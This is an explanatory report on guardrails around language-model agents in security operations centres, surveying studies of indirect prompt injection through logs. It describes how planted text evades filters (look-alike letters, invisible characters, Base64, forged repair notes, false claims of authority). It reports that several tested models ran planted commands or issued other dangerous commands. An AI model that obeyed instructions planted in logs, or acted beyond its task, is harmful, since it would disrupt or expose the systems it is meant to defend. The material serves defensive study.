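# Guardrails for AI components in automated security workflows: what they constrain and how reliable they are

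## AI steps in security workflows and the guardrails around them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and software that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Many SOCs now use large language models to read alerts, gather evidence, recommend a response and, in some deployments, start it. An AI step is any point in such a workflow where a model's output decides or influences what happens next. A guardrail is a technical or procedural limit on what an AI step may read, output or cause. It usually acts from outside the model, as a filter, a permission, checking code or a person's approval.

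### From log line to response

A web server logs each request it receives, including the time, the sender's address, the page, and some text that the sender's software supplies. Other machines record logins, running programs and changes to files. Security teams call these records telemetry and send them to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the platform gathers the logs in one place, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and a set of rules, and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

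Someone then has to make the first decision about the alert, whether to close it or escalate it, which is called triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which benchmarks models on this task, places triage at "tier 1" and deeper analysis at tiers 2 and 3. In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) cite surveys in which large SOCs receive more than 100,000 alerts a day and leave nearly 70% of them uninvestigated. Analysts who spend all day on false alarms miss real attacks or reach them late, a problem known as alert fatigue.

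If the alert passes triage, a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform can carry out part of the response. It runs playbooks, which are predefined procedures for a given kind of event, such as quarantining a machine, blocking some traffic or revoking a password. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the machines involved and disrupt the service they provide. This warning is about ordinary automation that doesn't use a language model.

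### From playbooks to models that choose the next step

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* divides this automation into three generations: hand-written scripts in the 2000s, SOAR playbooks from about 2015, and agents built on language models since 2024. Scripts broke easily and needed constant upkeep. Playbooks failed whenever an attack unfolded in a way their writers had not foreseen.

*Agentic Frameworks*, a guide by Ayenson from the security vendor Elastic, contrasts the "if X then Y" of a playbook with an agent's loop, in which the model reads the alert, picks a tool (such as a file-reputation service or the inventory of company machines), reads the result and picks again. If a detection rule treats every encoded command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, as malicious, the model can match a flagged script to an approved administration utility and mark the alert as a false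 alarm. But an agent is less predictable than a playbook, because it may act differently on two occasions when the prompts look identical, whereas one can read a playbook and list everything it might do.

Published evidence that replacing fixed rules with a model is worthwhile can be very thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared fixed triage rules with a small language model on six synthetic alerts. The model caught every real threat and the rules caught 75%, a difference of one alert.

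Security teams have adopted AI without waiting for better evidence. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on 444 responses, 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* covers a separate SANS survey, in which trust in the AI's decisions has become the most common obstacle to integration. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Their concern had also shifted from time-consuming false alarms to attacks a team might miss by relying too much on a model. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of these opinions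 are about models that are now well out of date.

### A web server under attack

For example, an attacker sends a request to a company's public web server, hoping to exploit a flaw that would let outsiders run commands on it. The server logs the request, including the User-Agent field, which is meant to identify the sender's software but can contain any text the sender chooses. A SIEM rule matches the request and triggers an alert. An AI model triages the alert, looks up what the server did in the few minutes after the request, finds an unfamiliar outgoing connection, and proposes isolating the server from the network.

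In Addington's design the proposal takes the form of a structured record: the type of action, the target's address, a justification, a risk level, the evidence with a reference to the log entry behind it, and a plan for undoing the action. Roy and Singh reach the same kind of proposal through a score, which for each candidate action is

0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact.

In the worked case, which involves a finance worker's stolen account, isolating the workstation scores 0.599 and disabling the account scores 0.498. The workstation's business impact was only 0.15, but a public web server matters more to the business than one desk computer. With an impact above roughly 0.49, isolation would have ranked second. The ranking therefore depends heavily on an impact value that somebody has to estimate.

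Isolation cuts the attacker off if the exploit worked, but if the exploit failed, it takes a healthy website offline and helps the attacker. Worse, the model might select the wrong machine. If that machine is a domain controller, which handles logins for the whole network, the mistake would lock out most of the company. Security teams call a system like this, whose loss disables many others, a Tier-0 asset.

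### Hostile input, privileged output, secret contents

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that make it unsafe to connect a model to this workflow without further precautions.

The first is that the people under investigation write part of the model's input. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes how researchers at the security firm Tenable showed this in a commercial product, Gemini Cloud Assist. They sent a crafted request to a Google Cloud service, which logged their text. When a user later asked the assistant to explain the log entry, it processed the planted text and displayed a link to a phishing page. The attack required no login. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the User-Agent field could carry the text, as in the web-server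 example. Google has since fixed the flaw.

Gemini Cloud Assist's output went to a person, who could still decline to click. The second property is that a SOC agent's output may go straight to machines, so a mistaken recommendation to block an address can take effect on every computer in the company. Koutidis and colleagues point out that the equivalent mistake in a factory or power station could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller.

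Their third concern is confidentiality. Logs routinely contain passwords, internal addresses and customers' data. Sending logs to a hosted model discloses this data to the company that runs it, and the model's reply can spread it further. The Tenable researchers described a variant of their attack in which the assistant would look up weaknesses in the victim's cloud permissions and put the findings in a link.

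### Prompt injection and what resembles it

Prompt injection changes what a model does through text planted in data the model reads. The relevant form here is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the AI system writes something that the system will later process.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can fix SQL injection permanently by declaring which part is data. A language model makes no such division; it receives the operator's instructions, the alert and the attacker's User-Agent text as one sequence of tokens and predicts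 what comes next. Training can make a model favour the operator's part of the sequence, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

An ordinary model error can look the same from outside as one caused by an attacker's instructions. Koutidis and colleagues ran simulated attacks against their own system. In one, an intruder was abusing a valid account. The model should have proposed disabling the account, but four times it proposed blocking the intruder's network address, which was the most prominent item in the log. In another, it correctly proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field.

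Some unusual input is harmless, such as a truncated log line, a username in an unfamiliar alphabet, an administrator's encoded script, or a burst of odd activity after a software update. A guardrail that treats unusual input as hostile will block all of these.

Attackers can also deceive a model without giving it instructions. Addington gives the case of an intruder who changes the timestamp on a malicious file so that it falls inside an approved update window. A filter that searches for planted instructions would find nothing. In the web-server example, forged log entries might make an innocent internal machine look like the source of the attack. Such filters don't help against false evidence or ordinary errors, but a limit on what the model can cause applies whatever went wrong earlier.

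### Where a guardrail can sit

Data passes five places where a team can put a check, and the form of the specification changes along the way.

| Position | In the web-server example | Usual form of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Screen the User-Agent text; mask passwords in the log | Filter pattern, trained classifier, or prompt text for a second model |
| On the model's output | Reject a proposal with missing fields, an unknown action or leaked secrets | Schema, closed list of actions, classifier |
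| Before execution | Look up the server's importance and the agent's rights, then allow, block or escalate | Written rule, permission |
| At a human gate | An analyst approves or refuses the isolation | Procedure: who may approve what, and on which evidence |
| After execution | Confirm that isolation worked; reconnect the server if it was a mistake | Monitoring rule, rollback procedure |

Koutidis and colleagues place guardrails at several of these positions. One screen checks the text going into the model, and another checks the reply for personal data and network details. The model must choose from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or quarantining a file. It supplies the address or filename, and separate code validates that argument and writes the command from a template. Roy and Singh focus more on the final stage, when the response is carried out. Their design begins each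 response as a dry run, keeps a way to roll it back, and monitors the network afterwards to see whether containment worked.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends guardrails at many points in a workflow because any single mechanism may fail. These include controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and points where people can interrupt a task, approve a decision or reverse the result. Checks that run after an action can only limit the damage. A team can reconnect an isolated server in minutes, but it may not be able to recover a deleted file.

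### A request and an enforced limit

An operator can also write a limit into the model's own prompt, which takes the least effort. For example, the prompt can tell the model never to isolate a domain controller. Such an instruction influences the output to a degree that experiments can measure, but it joins the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's text, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

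A policy engine, which is ordinary code between the model and the network controls, can enforce the same limit. The code takes the target's address from the proposal, looks it up in the inventory, and refuses the action if the entry is marked Tier-0. Addington gives a short proof that no manipulated log record can get a disruptive action past this rule, because the rule never reads the log. The proof assumes that the inventory labels every Tier-0 machine correctly, that the attacker cannot alter the inventory or the code, and that the tools carrying out an action do only what they are supposed to do. The policy engine does not protect machines that no rule covers, and it will not prevent a pointless isolation of the web server, which is not Tier-0.

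Permissions work in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If it had lacked write access to the logs, it could not have deleted them, however the request was worded.

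A second model acting as a screen falls between the two. The input screen of Koutidis and colleagues is a language model with its own prompt. Code outside that model enforces its verdict, so a blocked message never reaches the deciding model. But the verdict is still a model's judgement about text that an attacker may have written, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Error rates and broken guardrails

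A guardrail's recall is the share of bad inputs it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good inputs it wrongly stops. Either rate means little alone, since a screen that blocks everything has perfect recall. Koutidis and colleagues tested their screen on 200 hostile records and 1,000 harmless log lines. It caught 189 of the hostile records, a recall of 94.5%, and stopped one harmless line, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

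If a workflow processed 100,000 records a day and ten contained planted instructions, then at the rates above the screen would catch about nine of the ten. It would also stop about 100 harmless records, so more than nine in ten of the records it stopped would be harmless. The false-positive rate is also imprecise because it is based on a single error in 1,000 lines, and the true rate could be several times higher.

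In this field, "false positive" can mean either a SIEM alert with no attack behind it or a legitimate input or action that a guardrail stopped. Addington uses the clearer term "false rejection" for the second and reports a rate of 6% on valid responses to 20 genuine threats.

Neither rate covers failures of the guardrail itself, such as when the screen crashes, the inventory is unreachable, or a check times out. A broken guardrail can fail open, letting everything pass, or fail closed, letting nothing pass. Addington's prototype fails closed on missing data. It treats any machine absent from the inventory as Tier-0, so the policy blocks its isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain.

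Failing closed is generally the cautious choice for a destructive action, but in incident response, doing nothing can also cause harm. If an intruder did get in, they keep working while the web server waits to be isolated, and an attacker who learns how to break the guardrail can cause that delay on purpose. Having somebody there to take the case when the automation stops matters as much as the default.

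## Detecting planted instructions in logs and alerts

The first guardrail applied to a log record is usually an input screen, a filter or classifier that inspects text before the deciding model reads it. In the web-server example, the screen would check the User-Agent field for text written to influence the model. Screens use three main methods, and a team can chain them, starting with the one that needs the least compute.

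### Patterns, classifiers and a model with a question

Pattern matching checks each field against a list of suspicious phrases and formats, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions or a fake system label. It takes almost no compute, but an attacker can evade it easily because it compares character codes rather than their appearance. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same on screen but have different codes, so swapping one letter breaks a match. A zero-width character, which takes up no space on screen, can break a match by splitting a word. An attacker can also hide the whole phrase in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into plain text characters.

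A screen can undo these disguises before it looks for a match. Unicode normalisation converts variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, into one standard form. It does not turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so the screen also needs a table of look-alikes. It needs further steps to delete invisible characters and decode Base64. The screen should work on a copy, because a Cyrillic username can be legitimate and an analyst who investigates later needs the record as the server wrote it.

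Developers build a small classifier by training a language model, on many texts labelled as injections or harmless, to score new texts. The screen blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses, and lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A classifier can recognise wording that is not on any list if it resembles the training examples.

The third method is to ask a general language model. Koutidis and colleagues ask theirs to separate log lines that describe a security event, such as a failed login, from those that contain an attacker's instructions. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer screening prompt, under which the model should block attempts to override its instructions, change its role, extract its prompt or force a particular action. The model should also block malicious log content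 that "issues instructions to the AI rather than a human analyst", but allow ordinary discussion of prompt injection.

### What a screening model caught

The 94.5% recall of Koutidis and colleagues looks most impressive when compared with their baseline. They first had phi4:14b classify the test records by itself. This Microsoft model from December 2024 is small enough to run on one desktop machine. It caught 50 of the 200 hostile records, a recall of 25.0%, and flagged no harmless ones. Routing the same model through NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source toolkit for adding screening steps, raised recall to 94.5%.

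The model was the same in both runs, so the gain came from the way the toolkit questioned it. Without the toolkit, the model tended to answer "no" whenever a record did not look obviously like an injection. The researchers kept the toolkit's stock prompts, apart from some wording about security logs, and did not tune them on the test records. Results differed by category:

| Hostile records | Number | Bare model | With the screen |
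|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the AdvBench benchmark | 60 | 21.7% | 100% |
| Prompts from JailbreakBench | 40 | 35.0% | 100% |
| Prompts from HarmBench | 50 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Look-alike letters | 20 | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| Base64 encoding | 15 | 13.3% | 100% |
| Fake system label | 10 | 40.0% | 100% |
| Invisible characters | 5 | 40.0% | 100% |

Ten of the eleven misses were HarmBench prompts of moderate severity, which the screen classified as ambiguous. The last few categories are too small to conclude much from.

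Screening also raised the median time per record from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and one record in twenty took more than 27 seconds. A blocked record needs one model call and takes about half a second. A record that passes needs three calls in a row, for the screen, the analyst model and the check on its reply. Nearly all traffic is harmless and therefore needs all three calls. At 14 seconds each, one such machine would take about 39 hours to process 10,000 alerts one at a time. A 14-second delay is tolerable when a person has to approve the response anyway, but too long for a check on each login.

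The researchers tried two lighter filters in front of the screen. One was a pattern filter with Unicode normalisation, which caught all 50 disguised records, blocked no harmless ones and made no model calls. It reversed the same four disguises the researchers had applied, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. Overall recall rose slightly, to 95.0%. Because the filter could block records but not clear them, harmless traffic still went through all three model calls, and the median time hardly changed.

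The other filter was llama3.2:3b, a much smaller Meta model from 2024, which read every record first and forwarded only the suspicious ones to the full screen. Median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0% because the small model cleared 84 of the 200 hostile records without a second check. When the full screen rechecked the cleared records, recall returned to 95.0%, but the average rose to 3.64 model calls per record, compared with three for the full screen alone. A weak first stage therefore either misses attacks or saves no model calls. Koutidis and colleagues suggest merging the checks into one call and reusing verdicts for repeated log lines.

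Gazani and colleagues hid 20 payloads in alerts about events such as a cleared Windows audit log or a changed user account, then tested whether pattern rules and a screening model could detect them. The pattern rules, written for the open-source SIEM Wazuh, caught 3. The screening model, Google's Gemma 3 12B from March 2025, caught 18. Of the two it missed, one tried to make the AI misuse its tools, and the other successfully overrode the AI's instructions. The paper describes the records that leave the pattern stage as trusted, which is hard to accept because that stage missed 17 of the 20 payloads.

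Because the test used only 20 payloads, the screening model's true recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The paper gives no false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how many harmless alerts the model would have stopped. The result also does not independently confirm the first one, because the two papers share two authors and use the same toolkit.

### Repair notes in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that read cloud logs and fix faults. Shah placed 32 hostile entries and 10 harmless ones in real Amazon cloud resources, including error logs and software build output. A few of the hostile entries were explicitly framed as system overrides. Others read like routine operations text, with an error message followed by a recommended repair, sometimes citing a nonexistent runbook (a written procedure for a known fault). An attacker needs no special access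 to plant such an entry. Applications commonly log the input that caused an error, so any user who can trigger an error can put text in the log.

Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 hostile entries, and Google Cloud's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one hostile entry and one of the ten harmless ones. Amazon's guardrail product had no score because it does not inspect the results of an agent's tool calls, and the logs reach the agent through those results.

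Yet all the screens that could be tested flagged the same payloads when Shah removed the surrounding log. According to Shah, the log disguises the payloads because its timestamps, service names and error traces make the text look like ordinary operations, whereas the classifiers were trained on blunt commands. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its AI guardrails fall outside its reward programme.

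### Why the results conflict

Log formatting cannot be the whole explanation, because Koutidis and colleagues also embedded their prompts in web requests, system logs and login banners, and their screen caught nearly all of the prompts.

The two sets of payloads contain very different text. Every hostile record in the first study began as a prompt from one of three jailbreak benchmarks, which collect requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as requests for help with weapons or malware. Such requests stand out in a server log. They would also often be poor attacks on a SOC, because obtaining forbidden advice does not close an alert or isolate the wrong server. Shah's payloads contain instructions to do things the agent is meant to do, written in language that real logs contain.

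What the screen catches also depends on its instructions. The rule written by Gazani and colleagues tells the model to block log content addressed to the AI rather than to a human analyst. A repair note is addressed to whoever is on duty, so a screen that applied this rule correctly would let it pass. Widening the rule to cover every instruction would catch the note but also block genuine error messages, many of which include commands for an administrator to run.

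The screens also differed. One was a general model with a prompt about security logs, and the others were general-purpose commercial products. None of these papers tests a model prompted this way on LogJack's payloads or the commercial products on the jailbreak prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains. The content of the payloads probably explains more, because a forged repair note can be word for word the same as a genuine one, and then no reader can tell them apart without knowing who wrote them.

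High recall may also come from catching attacks that would have failed anyway. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classify 120 malicious log entries with different kinds of planted text. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never led the model to label an entry benign. False claims of authority, in which the text posed as a note from the security team, led it to label 68% of the malicious entries benign.

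A keyword filter had no measurable effect on the claims of authority. They succeeded 15% of the time with a prompt that marked log fields as untrusted and 22% of the time with the filter added, a difference within the margin of error. The filter helped more when the model wrote summaries. The most effective injection in that task forged the end of the log and added a fake verdict. Under the plainest prompt, it led the model to omit or play down the logged attack in 96% of cases. The untrusted-data prompt reduced this to 75%, and the filter brought it down to 27%.

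Shah's data fit this pattern. Prompt Shield flagged only one payload, a crude override that GPT-4o resisted in all five trials without a screen. Prompt Shield missed a note citing a fictitious procedure, and GPT-4o obeyed the note in all five trials.

Old test sets can mislead teams about which attacks still work. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published results, and it predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero. A team choosing a screen would learn more from testing it on text that fools the team's own deciding model than from a vendor's recall figure for known phrases.

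### Ten false blocks for each true one

Suppose that a workflow handles 10,000 alerts a day and one of them contains planted instructions, the same proportion as in the earlier example of 100,000 records. At the rates of Koutidis and colleagues, the screen makes about ten false blocks for each true one. If *p* is the share of alerts that contain an injection, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are genuine is

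*pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*),

and here it comes to 8.6%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 9.1%. The result depends almost entirely on how rare injections are and on the false positive rate. On a day when an attacker planted text in 100 alerts, the same screen would make about 95 true blocks and still only ten false ones.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the blocks to be genuine on an ordinary day. Demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 30,000 harmless lines without a mistake, so a test on 1,000 is too small. One mistake in 1,000 lines is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At those rates, the workflow might see anywhere between one false block every four days and 56 a day.

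The higher end is worth planning for because the harmless lines in the test came from a public collection of ordinary system logs, while a SIEM alert contains activity that a rule has already flagged as unusual. For example, an administrator's encoded script shares some features with a disguised injection, and the screening prompt includes a specific warning about encoded text.

Recall would also fall if attackers wrote plausible repair notes. If the workflow received one injected alert a day, a screen with 94.5% recall would miss about one every 18 days. A screen that caught one in 32, as two did in Shah's test, would miss all but about one a month.

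### What to do with a blocked alert

Most teams can manage ten extra checks a day, but only if somebody sees the blocked alerts. A screen that discards them gives attackers a new way to hide. An intruder could add a crude injection to the exploit request so that the screen would discard the record of the exploit along with the planted text. Koutidis and colleagues' proxy returns a standard refusal to the calling software instead of an analysis. If that software treated a refusal as "no action needed", it would close the alert.

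Gazani and colleagues avoid this problem by turning the block into an alert. When their screen stops a record, the surrounding code returns a fixed fallback answer so the workflow can continue. It also writes a separate log entry that gives the check that stopped the record, the reason, and the network address the record came from. The SIEM reads this entry and raises a new high-severity alert for the analysts. Treating the planted text as evidence is sensible because ordinary website visitors rarely write instructions to a language model.

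The original alert should also stay open, with its own severity and place in the queue. Most blocks will be false positives, and the blocked alerts will still need triage because some will be real attacks that contain no injection. The new alert should go to a person, or at least omit the suspicious text. Otherwise the workflow would feed the same text to the same model again.

Gazani and colleagues' pattern stage masks suspicious text instead of blocking the whole alert. It replaces recognised phrases with a fixed marker and passes on the rest, so triage continues without delay. But it removes only what its patterns recognise. If an attacker puts the exploit and the planted text in the same field, a broad mask may also hide part of the evidence from the model, so the original record should stay in storage for an analyst.

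### When planted text reaches the model

A planted instruction that passes the screen succeeds only if the deciding model follows it. Shah tested eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026. Each could read the logs and issue cloud and shell commands, which the test software intercepted and recorded but did not run. Shah gave each model all 32 hostile entries five times, for 160 trials per model. The first three columns of figures come from trials in which the prompt said that the assistant could investigate and fix problems. For the last column, the prompt also told the assistant to report its findings and not execute any fixes.

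| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Noticed the injection | Issued the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% |
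| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The models in the table are from different generations. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, whereas the Claude models were only a few months old at the time. Six of the 32 entries were written to make the agent run an attacker's code, for example by downloading a script and executing it. The two Claude models never complied, while the other six did at least once, with Llama and Gemini complying in 29 trials out of 30.

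With two sentences added to the prompt, every model except Llama issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, a large drop for such a small change. Llama still issued it in nearly a third. The added instruction also doesn't help an agent whose job is to carry out the response. An agent that only reports can do damage too, as with the misleading summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

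The two Claude models detected most of the injections but still issued dangerous commands. Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in 31 of 160 trials it issued a different command that the test software classed as dangerous, a category that includes changes to permissions and firewall settings. Shah attributes these commands to the model's own attempts to investigate and repair the fault described in the log. A model that detects one planted line still has the rest of the false story in its input. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified an entry as suspicious and removed the web address to which the planted command would have sent data, but then issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system.

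The results on harmless logs complicate this explanation. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 18% of trials on logs that contained no attack and 15.6% of trials on hostile ones, so the latter figure may have little to do with injection. Sonnet 4.6 issued none in 50 harmless trials, which makes the planted text a more likely cause of its dangerous commands. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of harmless trials. A model that acts on any command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker, and an injection screen would not help. All these figures depend on pattern rules for classifying commands as dangerous, which Shah had not validated.

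### Newer models

Models have improved since April, at least on the tests their developers report. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the test results published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark's 1,804 attacks, across 37 scenarios, were selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. They try to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or spend money.

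An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. For most others, it was between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because the other developers' public services may have included extra safeguards.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, although Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users least often of the models compared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

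TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and external content, which is how logs reach a model.

These numbers depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 obeyed planted instructions in 8.8% of LogJack's trials, but VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded with a single attempt and 78.6% within 200.

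The measured success rate also depends on the set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark, less than half the rate on the later version, which had 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since adaptive attacks may still succeed.

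Security work could also produce different results from the benchmark. When a request to Fable 5.1 triggers a classifier for dangerous cyber content, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in about half of the benchmark's coding runs. A SOC agent reads exploit traffic all day, so the older model might often answer its requests. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded at about the same rate either way, in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of the rest.

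More importantly, the Gray Swan benchmark counts harmful actions, but an intruder in a SOC may only need the model to mislabel one alert. If the model labels the malicious request to the web server "benign", the alert closes and nobody isolates anything. Pandey and Bhujang measured that outcome directly, on a model from 2024. A low rate of harmful actions on the benchmark is good evidence that a new model will seldom run a planted command, but weaker evidence that it will not dismiss a real attack because the log contains a forged note from the security team.

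## Keeping attacker-written text away from the model that decides

An input screen has to recognise hostile text, so it misses hostile text that looks routine. The alternative is to apply the same safeguard to every field an outsider could have written, whether or not it looks hostile. A team can label the text as data, replace it with a placeholder, or give it to a second model that cannot act. In the web-server example, the safeguard would apply to the User-Agent field of every request.

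These methods don't classify individual records, so they don't wrongly block harmless ones. However, they give the deciding model less information, and the omitted part may include the attack.

A team first has to know which fields outsiders can write. Pandey and Bhujang include requested web addresses, form contents, DNS lookups, attempted usernames and the User-Agent field. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that reach a production SIEM, then tested whether text planted in each one reaches and influences the agents.

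### Marking data as data

The simplest method leaves the text in the prompt and labels it. Software wraps each log field in tags, and the system prompt identifies anything between the tags as untrusted data, not an instruction. Spotlighting, a technique described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), also encodes the untrusted text to distinguish it from the operator's.

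Pandey and Bhujang compared four ways of presenting logs to gpt-4o-mini: plain text, tagged fields, tagged fields with a keyword filter, and tagged fields with the output restricted to a few fixed forms. They tested each against four kinds of planted text: direct orders, false claims of authority, forged log structure (such as a fake end-of-log marker), and orders disguised as encoded data. The model had to label a record, summarise it or recommend a response. Each of the 48 combinations included 120 malicious records. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four kinds of planted text.

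| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags and restricted output | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the problem because they include direct orders and fake encoding, which seldom worked even on the unprotected model. For the other two kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 50% without a defence and just under 25% with restricted output.

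Summarization was the most vulnerable task. The forged log structure that spoiled 96% of undefended summaries still spoiled 38% when the model had to use a template. Most spoiled summaries left the attack out or played it down, and they rarely labeled it benign explicitly, so a check for such labels would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

Restricting the output does not help the model read the log correctly. When the task was to label records, false claims of authority succeeded more often with restricted output (33%) than with tags alone (15%). The experiment tested only one small model from 2024 on synthetic logs, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

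In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. This is so far from Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% that neither figure can be treated as typical.

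Input filtering, a hardened prompt and output validation together reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, which left a success rate of 8.4%. An intruder who wants to hide one particular alert may get only one try, but one who wants an agent to do something harmful can keep sending requests. If each attempt independently had an 8.4% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 58% chance of at least one success.

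Karanjai and colleagues also split planted instructions across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would get only fragments. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Newer models mostly ignore planted instructions, but labeling text as untrusted doesn't protect them from false information. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 triage simulated attacks, with an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed strings that resembled instructions made flash-lite close one case but didn't make Gemini 4 close any.

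Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Flash-lite had closed 19 of 46 attacks with no planted text, and the attacker got it to close 15 of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 24 after one attempt and no more within four attempts. The successful texts were false cover stories, such as a claim that a debugger was running as part of an authorised emergency fix, and telling the model that a field contains data does not help against them.

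### A false diagnosis in the error log

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar deception in AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which diagnose and repair faults in online services. These agents read much the same telemetry as a SOC agent.

The attacker starts outside the system, with no special access and no knowledge of the agent. An automated tool explores the service's public pages, then sends malformed requests with the planted text in nearly every field it can change. Some of the text enters the telemetry through the resulting error records. The burst of errors also triggers an alert that starts the agent, which reads the telemetry to find out what went wrong.

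The planted text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors, such as an incompatible software version, and describes a repair that would make the system less secure. It contains no command to abandon the task or disregard instructions. The agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, and both appear to be in the log.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get agents to propose three harmful repairs: adding the attacker's software source, returning to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They used three test applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are both now old. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Another model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked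 by hand.

Ordinary prompt injections that carried the same kind of repair never succeeded, even in the setup that was easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those runs. Two classifiers that look for injections missed all of the false diagnoses, and another missed 85% of them.
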